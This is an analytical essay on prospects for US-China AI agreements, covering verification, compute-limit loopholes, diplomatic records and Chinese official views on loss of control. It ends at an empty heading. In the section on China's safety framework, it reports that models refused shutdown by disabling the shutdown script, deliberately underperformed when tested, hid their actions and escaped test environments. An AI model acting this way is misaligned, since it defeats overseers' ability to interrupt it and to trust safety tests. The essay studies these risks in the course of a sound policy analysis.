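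The American security company FireEye reported in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that successful break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of working from China had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement was announced. FireEye suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganization of the military, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. The agreement may therefore have confirmed a decline that was already under way.

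The retreat did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was by then "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two men they said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. According to the indictment, hackers broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach the clients' networks. Prosecutors said the campaign began in about 2014, so some of the theft had apparently continued through the quiet period. China denied the charges.

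People still disagree about how much China ever complied. Some analysts think theft really fell, then rose again as the trade war began in 2018. Others think the work passed from the army to more careful hackers at the Ministry of State Security, and that FireEye's numbers fell partly because its analysts caught fewer of these hackers. The agreement's wording also leaves room for argument, because it allowed theft to help an air force but not an airliner manufacturer, and a stolen jet engine design can help both.

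An AI agreement could have the same weakness. Researchers who study how a model behaves in order to make it safer often learn how to make it more capable, so a ban on capabilities research that allowed safety research would invite similar excuses. The 2015 case is fairly good evidence that China will change its behavior under pressure but will not keep an unverified promise for long.

### The banned gas

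CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 required developing countries to stop producing it by 2010. China reported that it had stopped in 2007. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly for decades.

Scientists can check for new CFC-11 emissions without anyone's permission. CFC-11 breaks down in the atmosphere at a known rate of about 2% a year. If the total amount falls by less than that, new emissions must account for the difference. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in the journal Nature that the decline had slowed by half after 2012. They calculated that global emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year (25%) higher in 2014–2016 than in the decade before 2012, and concluded that the extra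 gas probably came from eastern Asia.

That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London, reported that eighteen companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted making foam with CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal substitutes. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced the gas using measurements from a South Korean and a Japanese island and models of how the wind had carried it. They found that eastern China's emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. There were too few measuring stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

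The Chinese government began a nationwide inspection of foam makers in 2018, and emissions fell quickly. Sunyoung Park, of Kyungpook National University in South Korea, and colleagues estimated in 2021 that eastern China had emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019. That was 10,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014–2017, and somewhat less than before the illegal production began. Emissions of related chemicals had started to fall a year or two earlier, so the crackdown may not be the only reason for the drop.

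Nobody has shown that Beijing ordered the production or knew its extent, and the correction was real. But about five years passed between the start of the rise and its exposure, and a delay that long would be a serious problem for an AI agreement. If China secretly ran at full speed for five years while the United States kept to half speed, it would gain thirty months and turn an eight-month deficit into a lead of nearly two years. Slow detection also makes cooperation harder to sustain in the repeated game described earlier. With the prisoner's dilemma numbers, a government had to value the next round at least a third as much as the present one for cooperation to hold. If cheating goes unnoticed for five rounds, that minimum rises to about 80%. AI training releases no gas for neighboring countries to measure, so an agreement would need other ways of catching violations.

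### A treaty Beijing meant to keep

The example of the foam makers suggests that China's leaders could sign a treaty, intend to keep it and still fail to enforce it.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, begins with a twenty-year ban on superintelligence. Governments would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, and developers would need a license to train any model with more than a set amount of compute. National regulators, independent of politics, would enforce the rules and could stop training runs, revoke licenses, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies.

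China's regulators answer to the Party, and their power varies with what the leadership wants. In November 2020 they halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, one of the country's largest financial technology companies, two days before trading was due to start. Few regulators anywhere could have done that. But an agency with the same powers would have much more trouble stopping a laboratory that the leadership regarded as a national champion. It might start by overlooking a small omission in a report on a training run, and then find it awkward to object to the next omission.

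Much of the daily enforcement would also fall to local governments. Their officials advance by delivering growth and investment, and a successful AI laboratory brings both. During China's campaign against smog from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong, the same two provinces where the CFC-11 was concentrated, protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. In 2018 a court in neighboring Shanxi convicted sixteen people, including a city's former environment chief, of tampering with six air-quality stations about a hundred times. Conditions improved when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. A treaty could likewise send central or international inspectors directly to laboratories. It could also offer local officials equipment and training, which would give outsiders a polite reason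 to be present.

Companies would have their own ways to get around a limit. If the limit were 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for each training run, a laboratory could train ten specialized models with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each and combine them into one system that sends every question to the most suitable specialist. It would have used nine times the limit without breaking it in any single run. The result would probably be weaker than one model trained with all that compute, but stronger than the regulator expected. A laboratory could also buy smuggled chips that appear in no records, or let a finished model use more compute on each answer, which a limit on training does not restrict.

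Internal oversight might not stop this. In 2023 Google suspended the app of Pinduoduo, a large Chinese online retailer, after finding malware in versions of it. CNN reported that a team of about a hundred employees had looked for weaknesses in Android phones to exploit, and had at first targeted users in rural areas and small towns to reduce the risk of exposure. Western companies do such things too. Volkswagen, for example, programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. But American regulators and courts could pursue Volkswagen without a ruling party's approval.

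Frontier AI would be easier to monitor than foam. Making foam takes a small factory and a few drums of chemicals, while training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity. Only about a dozen Chinese companies attempt it, and Beijing could watch them closely if it chose to. China also sometimes admits foreign inspectors. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit some of its civil nuclear facilities and work alongside regulators who are no more independent than those who would oversee AI. For a treaty with China, competent inspectors with direct access to the sites would therefore matter more than regulators who are independent on paper.

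Beijing could also lose interest in complying. China still wants foreign chips and the machines to make them, so a treaty that offered access to either would give it a reason to comply. Once Chinese factories could supply enough advanced chips, that incentive would be gone, and the treaty would need others.

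## The case for smaller agreements first

Some people accept that China and the United States will not soon agree on how fast to develop AI, but think the two countries could agree on other things. They usually suggest that the two warn each other about accidents, keep people in charge of weapons, deny dangerous AI to terrorists and criminals, and share safety research. The more hopeful among them expect such agreements to make a slowdown possible later.

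### Why start small

The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) came out ten days before the two presidents met at the White House in September. Its title continues "Don't count them out either", which sums up this view fairly well.

In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke calls for Beijing to work with other countries on the threats that both sides recognize. She points to an essay that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published the day after Amodei's. Chen worried most about deepfakes and influence operations that could upset social stability, then about cyberattacks, and did not mention human extinction. His list makes small agreements look more likely, but it also suggests that they might not expand, because a government can fight deepfakes and hacking with rules on how people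 use AI, without limiting how capable the models become.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that both also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

Amodei proposed starting with small agreements when he addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September, eleven days after his essay on pacing the frontier. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, the first agreements would be ones that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system.

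The main argument for starting with smaller agreements is that a government loses little if the other side breaks one. Suppose a government gains *g* points from keeping a promise if the other side keeps it too, and loses *l* points if the other side does not. Keeping the promise is worthwhile when the probability that the other side will keep it is above *l*/(*g* + *l*). In the stag hunt described earlier, *g* and *l* were both 1, so each government had to think the other at least 50% likely to slow down. If the promise is instead to report AI accidents, and mutual reporting is also worth 1 point but a government that reports alone loses only 0.1 points, from embarrassment, the threshold falls to about 9%, so two governments that deeply distrust each other could still sign.

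Misuse by outsiders is an even easier subject, because neither government has to give up anything it wants for itself. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury officials named "security and threats from nonstate actors" as an area for cooperation, according to Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*

Testing is another possible starting point, since institutions in both countries already do some of it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, requires tests for extreme risks before a model's release, and California makes developers report critical safety incidents, including the theft of a model and loss of control. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), suggests that governments keep some tests classified while scientists standardize others for international use.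 Standardized tests would at least let the two countries compare results. Sharing the results themselves would be harder, because a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon can also be used as instructions for designing one.

These agreements could make a slowdown more likely in two ways. If both governments kept them, each might become more confident that the other would keep a promise to slow down. Shared reports of accidents might also make racing look less attractive, whatever the governments thought of each other. An incident channel could supply evidence from both American and Chinese models, of the kind that Singer thinks might change Chinese attitudes. Making racing less attractive matters most if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because each government would then do better by racing even if it trusted the other to slow down.

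### What the two governments have agreed

The diplomatic record begins in November 2023, when China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" (quoted in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*) and promised to study those risks together. The declaration set no limits on AI and was not legally binding.

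In November 2023, Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to hold government talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials said it was the first time China had made such a statement. The United States did not have to change its policy, since a 2022 review had already committed its military to human control. The two leaders said nothing about AI in the systems that warn of an attack or advise a president on how to respond, and they set up no way to check that either side kept to the statement.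 *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published by Sandia National Laboratories, notes that by the following spring the Trump administration had not indicated whether it would continue the AI talks.

Press accounts differ on whether Trump and Xi agreed on an AI "protocol" when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) first lists a promise to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", then an invitation for Xi to visit Washington. The two governments also set up a Board of Trade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* concludes that the board would probably handle goods such as farm products and leave AI and advanced chips aside. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) were more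 positive and wrote that the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. Talks were slow to follow. China's commerce ministry said in September that the two countries had only just held their "first" dialogue on AI, evidently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva.

That dialogue was part of trade negotiations in New York on 20 September between Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng. The Chinese report, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Four days later Trump posted that AI would be a big topic at the summit but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and said China wanted the same. A few hours later Xi, standing beside him, spoke of a responsibility to keep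 AI under human control.

The summit produced two agreements on AI, which each government described differently. The White House announced that the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and had agreed to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents" (*President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026). China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November", and a channel for "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts.

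The differences are small, but oddly they include the technology's name. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept calling it AI. If the two governments cannot give the same account of a name, they will probably have trouble agreeing on what counts as an "incident", which neither defined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Without a clear requirement, a government could withhold almost anything and still claim to have complied.

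Trump immediately played down the agreements. On 26 September he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead should not open up its technology, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Advocates of small steps hope for something like that drift, so Kratsios was ruling out much of what they want from the talks. China was more welcoming, at least in public. A few days later, Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that Beijing wanted the talks to continue.

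On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would advance at the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, and would cover model-testing methods as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had still not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

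Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed what the word meant. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made by AI, and no major military action by AI alone. This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but is vaguer. Bessent did not define a major action. He also spoke of "SI", so the pledge could cover the targeting software that armies use today or only machines that do not exist yet. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge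 of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

The Chinese record is much shorter. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. The report does not mention guardrails, military AI or the dialogue. Governments often leave things out of such summaries, so the omission does not prove Bessent wrong. But the specific claims about Shenzhen come from the American side, and China could later deny them without contradicting anything it has published.

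It is also unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. The governments may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the session, but the Chinese account does not describe it as one. After three years of diplomacy, China and the United States have a dialogue, a promised channel and some general statements about human control, none of which requires either country to delay, test or report any model.

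### From the hotline to SALT

Some commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is useful because the Washington-Moscow hotline came before a major arms agreement, though nine years passed between the two.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link. That August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Each could detect most of these tests from a distance, but they could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left those out.

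In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson proposed talks with the Soviet Union on limiting missiles and missile defenses. The talks were about to begin in 1968 when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson called them off. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, under Richard Nixon. In May 1972 they produced a treaty limiting missile defenses and a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

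The hotline was useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Johnson used it to explain that American planes flying towards the fighting were going to help a damaged American ship. But other changes contributed more to SALT. By the late 1960s, both countries had satellites that could count missile launchers without anyone's permission. The Soviet Union had also built up from about 100 land-based long-range missiles in 1963 to about 1,500 in 1972, so a freeze no longer locked it into a large disadvantage. The arms race continued throughout the years of small steps, and it continued after 1972 because the freeze did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

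Some of the small steps also came out of the large negotiation. In September 1971 the SALT negotiators produced an agreement on nuclear accidents, which is a closer model for an AI incident channel than the hotline was. The hotline had operated for eight years without a list of what the two countries had to report. The 1971 agreement specified this, including any unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and certain planned missile launches in the other's direction.

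The history gives little support to the idea that small promises build enough trust for large ones. One reason is that keeping an easy promise is weak evidence that a government would keep a harder one. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 30% chance that China would honor a slowdown. Suppose also that a China that would honor one keeps a small promise 95% of the time. If the promise is so easy that a China planning to cheat on a slowdown would still keep it 80% of the time, seeing it kept raises the American estimate only to 34%. If the promise is hard enough that the cheating China would keep it just 20% of the time, the estimate rises to 67%, which is enough for cooperation in the stag hunt. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones. Sharing a phone number is an easy promise, while letting foreign experts test an unreleased model would be closer to the hard kind.

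### Can talks replace action?

Critics of small steps fear that governments will treat the talks as a substitute for limits. Leaders can point to a dialogue when voters ask what they are doing about AI, while companies carry on as before. Trump's remarks in September fit this worry, since he agreed to the dialogue and rejected any slowdown within about a day.

China also has a record of breaking off talks to make a political point. American diplomats complain that it ended climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan, according to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*. It cut off several military channels at the same time. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. China might also ignore an AI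 channel during a quarrel, when both countries would need it most.

Chinese officials have their own reasons to be wary. Some people in China fear that sharing safety data is a trick to obtain Chinese technology. Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior country, partly because of the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century. Washington tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, which did little to reassure Chinese officials.

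Defenders of small steps can reply that the talks have not displaced a slowdown, because neither president was offering one. Beijing had rejected Amodei's version, and Trump had called the idea a conspiracy. A few officials discussing how to test models use few of the resources a larger negotiation would need, and they could settle some of its questions early, including what counts as an incident and whose tests both sides accept. This reply is convincing if the officials do settle those questions. If they meet for a year and still haven't defined an incident, the critics will have a much better case.

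Time is a harder problem for the step-by-step approach. It took nine years to get from the hotline to SALT, while Amodei estimated that a dangerous swarm of AI agents was six to twelve months away. But the first arms control agreements of the Cold War came quickly once Washington and Moscow were frightened. The two governments had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958 without success, then agreed on both the hotline and a partial ban within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis. Their negotiators already knew each other and had drafts to work from. A serious AI accident could have a similar effect on Washington and Beijing, provided they were still able to negotiate afterward.

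## Does the Chinese government believe AI could escape human control?

People often disagree about whether China would join a slowdown because they disagree about what its leaders believe. Tegmark's argument that Beijing would restrain its own companies works only if those leaders fear losing control of AI. If they saw loss of control as a foreign worry, or as a matter for the police, they would want something in return for every restriction they accepted. Outsiders cannot see what the Politburo believes, but Chinese institutions have published a lot about loss of control since 2023, and their wording has become much stronger.

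### How to weigh a Chinese text

A Chinese text's legal force often differs from its political weight. Laws and ministry regulations bind companies. Most technical standards are only recommendations, although companies tend to follow them because regulators use them to judge applications. A speech by Xi Jinping doesn't bind companies, but ministries have to turn it into policy, so it can matter more than a minor regulation. Party journals rank lower. The leading one is Qiushi, and the Party generally treats what it prints as a political guideline, according to Table.Media's *National security* (2026). Articles that appear only on the journal's website and commentaries by individual scholars carry less weight.

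Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so an official who writes about AI *anquan* may be thinking of hackers, leaked data or forbidden opinions rather than a loss of human control. In *Chinese Assessments of AI* (Arcesati and Creemers, 2024), Rogier Creemers of Leiden University concluded from four Chinese documents that managing risk was a first priority, "particularly where threats to regime integrity" were at stake. The usual term for loss of control, *shikong*, is also ambiguous, since it can describe an AI office assistant that deletes the wrong files or a superintelligence that takes over the world.

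For a slowdown, it also matters whether a text limits what AI laboratories may develop or only how people may use it. For example, requiring companies to label AI-generated pictures does nothing to slow the development of the next model.

### What the binding rules cover

China's main binding rules on chatbots and similar systems are the generative AI measures issued in July 2023 by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and six other agencies. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. But the measures exempt organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can train a model of any size and use it internally, even to do AI research. Recursive self-improvement would begin inside a laboratory, and these rules would not apply until the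 company offered the result to customers.

Under a February 2024 technical standard for testing content, a provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. These thresholds make sense for offensive answers, where a few failures do limited harm, but they would not catch a rare but serious failure. A model that tried to evade its operators once in every 10,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without trying to.

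Rules on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, address loss of control more directly. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The guidelines also require that users keep the final say over an agent's decisions. They list "operational loss of control" as a risk alongside data poisoning and software flaws, which suggests that the drafters were thinking more about malfunctioning products than superintelligence. Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside testers but do not provide for the independent monitors inside companies that Anthropic has proposed.

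Courts also put some pressure on AI companies after something goes wrong. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that China's Supreme People's Court wants judges to hold providers of generative AI software liable only if they were at fault, not merely because harm occurred. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. That gives companies a reason to supervise their agents, but it would do little about a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

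China has no general AI law. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out of the 2025 plan. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. On 3 November the state planning agency said that China would speed up the legislation itself and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The life cycle includes training, so these standards could cover development, which the 2023 measures deliberately excluded. But the agency only announced an intention, and standards for training a model safely would not necessarily limit how capable it becomes.

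### Three versions of a safety framework

The fullest official discussion of loss of control is in the AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice of the framework's third version, a national cybersecurity standards committee known as TC260 drew it up under the guidance of the regulator, the CAC, with help from research institutes and companies. The framework is guidance that companies can ignore without penalty, but it is useful as evidence because of who drafted and supervised it.

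The first version, in September 2024, treated loss of control as a distant possibility. The drafters said they could not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In September 2025 they added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and only then begin to gather resources and copy itself. They also made "preventing loss of control" one of the framework's principles. According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, which mentioned the possibility of "AI breaking loose", the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

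Much of the 2025 version still dealt with more familiar worries. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, pointed to the document's warnings that disinformation could threaten social stability and that AI could help others seize "discourse power", meaning influence over what people talk about online.

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, though a 130-page document in two languages must have been in preparation long before. Its preface says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimize and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether AI's speed and direction will exceed what humans can predict and control. Two years earlier, the committee had described only a possibility it could not rule out.

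It also cited industry reports of specific incidents. In those reports, some models refused users' instructions to shut down, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script to keep going. Some noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a better verdict. Others broke out of a closed test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores, which closely matches OpenAI's account of its own agents in July. The committee concluded that such behavior makes it harder to interrupt AI systems or trust safety test results. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, takes the warning about self-acceleration as a sign that Beijing recognizes the danger, and argues that both countries should slow the race.

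The drafters themselves did not draw that conclusion. Their opening principles make "innovative development" of AI the first priority and call for a tolerant attitude towards research. They want regulators to test new systems in "sandboxes", controlled settings where companies can make mistakes without being punished. On catastrophic risks, they promise to study norms that everyone could agree on. They also propose grading AI systems by how intelligent they are, where they are used and how widely. A regulator could one day use such grades to limit development, but the principles do not do so now.

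The framework's section on technical weaknesses discusses models refusing to shut down, and it also lists foreign export controls, because they could cut off China's supply of chips. The committee evidently thinks a model that resists shutdown is a real problem, but that doesn't mean it would rank that problem above the shortage of chips.

### Xi and his security minister

Xi has the most authority of anyone who has spoken on the subject. In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and governments should keep it "always under human control", according to the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. He spoke four days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in, so that incident cannot explain his remarks.

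MIRI's collection of encouraging quotations includes Xi's call to prevent loss of control, but the full sentence gives less support for a slowdown. In the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against losing control of it. He assumes AI will advance quickly and wants safeguards to keep up. He also compares AI to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily, and calls it a "rare, historic opportunity" for growth.

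State media did not present the speech as a warning about superintelligence either. Xi had asked countries to take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. Two days later, Xinhua, the state news agency, gave ethics, data security and regulation as examples of such risks (Wei Yukun (魏玉坤) and colleagues, 2026, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之二*). The phrase can cover loss of control, since TC260 uses the same two categories and lists escape from human control under secondary risks. But lower-level officials could fully carry out Xi's instructions just by protecting data better.

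Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote at greater length in his September essay, which appeared in the CAC's magazine. A minister's signed article is not binding, but it shows how a powerful ministry understands the subject. The finance site Jinrongjie published Chen's list of six risks as *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), roughly "AI development brings six major risks". The list starts with deepfakes and influence operations, as threats to political security. It continues with cyberattacks, for which Chen names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, then espionage, foreign technology monopolies, disruption to society and the transformation of war. All six risks come from people who use AI or from laws that lag behind it, and none involves an AI system escaping its makers' control.

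Chen made the same omission in April as in September. In a Qiushi article summarized by the consultancy Trivium China (2026), he wrote about AI's "tremendous impact" on "future warfare and human civilization". His example was the use of AI to find targets and support decisions in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, and he worried about how enemies would use AI that worked as intended.

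Looking for enemies is part of a security minister's job, so Chen's list may reflect his role more than the leadership's views. His ministry does pay some attention to risks from AI itself. Four days after the essay, it released details of a case in which AI had "hijacked" a website and secretly set up an "underground forum", according to Beijing Daily.

Chen's proposed remedies are closer to what a slowdown would need than his list of risks is. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wants a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and faster work on laws covering research and development as well as use. Both would help a government enforce a limit, but they would be just as useful for monitoring what people say online. Chen also wants more research on chips and software so that China depends less on others. He opens his essay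 by calling innovation the "primary driving force" and security the baseline, as translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026).

### The warning in Qiushi

The strongest warning is in an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) in the 16 November issue of Qiushi, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival, which is much the same warning that advocates of a slowdown in California give.

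Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence*, a survey of reactions to the essay, that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that it does not ask anyone to slow down. The translation is also open to dispute. Some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa*, the term translated as "intelligence explosion", more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence, which need not involve AI rapidly improving itself, though the sentence about human survival is harder to interpret mildly.

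On 27 November, eight days after Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, Qiushi's website reprinted the part of the essay that contains the warning, under the title *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), or "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?". The reprint ends before the proposed solutions, so the editors evidently thought the dangers were worth publishing again on their own.

Those solutions disappoint people who want a slowdown. Qing Yuan complains that countries take years to agree on a single technical standard while AI changes constantly, so the rules keep falling behind. Qing Yuan proposes to speed up the rules rather than slow the technology, by using AI itself to find weaknesses, detect forgeries and respond to emergencies. Qing Yuan also wants governments to draw red lines, without naming any, and to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. They should begin with non-sensitive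 subjects, such as weather warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief.

Cooperation on weather forecasting will not stop a frontier model from developing its own goals. Qing Yuan would answer that great powers that distrust each other have to start somewhere, and the essay blames much of the distrust on unnamed countries that restrict exports and form exclusive clubs. Still, a reader who took the essay's warning about human survival literally would expect more urgent proposals.

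An earlier article on the journal's website was franker about the speed of development. In July, after OpenAI's disclosure, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) fairly summarized the debate in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). The article explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because nobody gave it another goal. It also cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and the doubts of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. Zhong Yan concludes that more and more people see the risk as real, but that refusing to develop AI is never the answer, and that leading companies should proceed prudently and add guardrails.

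Zhong Yan also blames the incident on the American preference for letting markets lead. Chinese writers can use loss of control to criticize the United States, which gives them a reason to discuss it even if they aren't much afraid of it. This motive is a less convincing explanation for the framework, which doesn't describe the rebellious models as American, or for the warning in Qiushi, which is about frontier models in general.

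The Party press has continued this theme since. On 1 December, People's Daily published *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), or "Speed up the building of a safe and controllable system of AI development", which opened by calling safety and control an increasingly important precondition for high-quality development. Like Xi's speech, it presents safety as serving development.

### What China proposes to other countries

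China's international proposals follow the same pattern. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It asks developers to make AI more predictable and to ensure that it always remains under human control, a phrase that attracted attention when it was used again in 2026. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. The thirteen points of the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 include building computing infrastructure, sharing data, and assessing and testing for risks. Both are diplomatic statements that don't bind any government, including China's, and neither limits AI development.

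The main new institution is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is to have its headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in that city in July 2025, and Xi promoted it that autumn at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, see it as part of a Chinese ambition to build alternative institutions for governing AI. They report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Pax Silica, the American-led group, had 24 signatories by then.

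In Shanghai, Xi presented WAICO as a response to requests from developing countries. He offered them 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, joint centers for AI applications with six regional organizations, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Much of this is popular with governments. In consultations before a July UN meeting on AI, they were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other participants put safety first. An organization that offers help with capacity can therefore expect more members than one that would restrict AI.

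TC260 names WAICO as a platform for cooperating on safety and aligning technical standards. Shared standards could eventually be useful because they let countries compare test results. But Xi did not describe WAICO as having any power to inspect laboratories or stop a training run. WAICO was also founded to spread AI, so its purpose would have to change considerably before it could enforce a slowdown, even if China wanted it to.

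### Could the state pull the plug?

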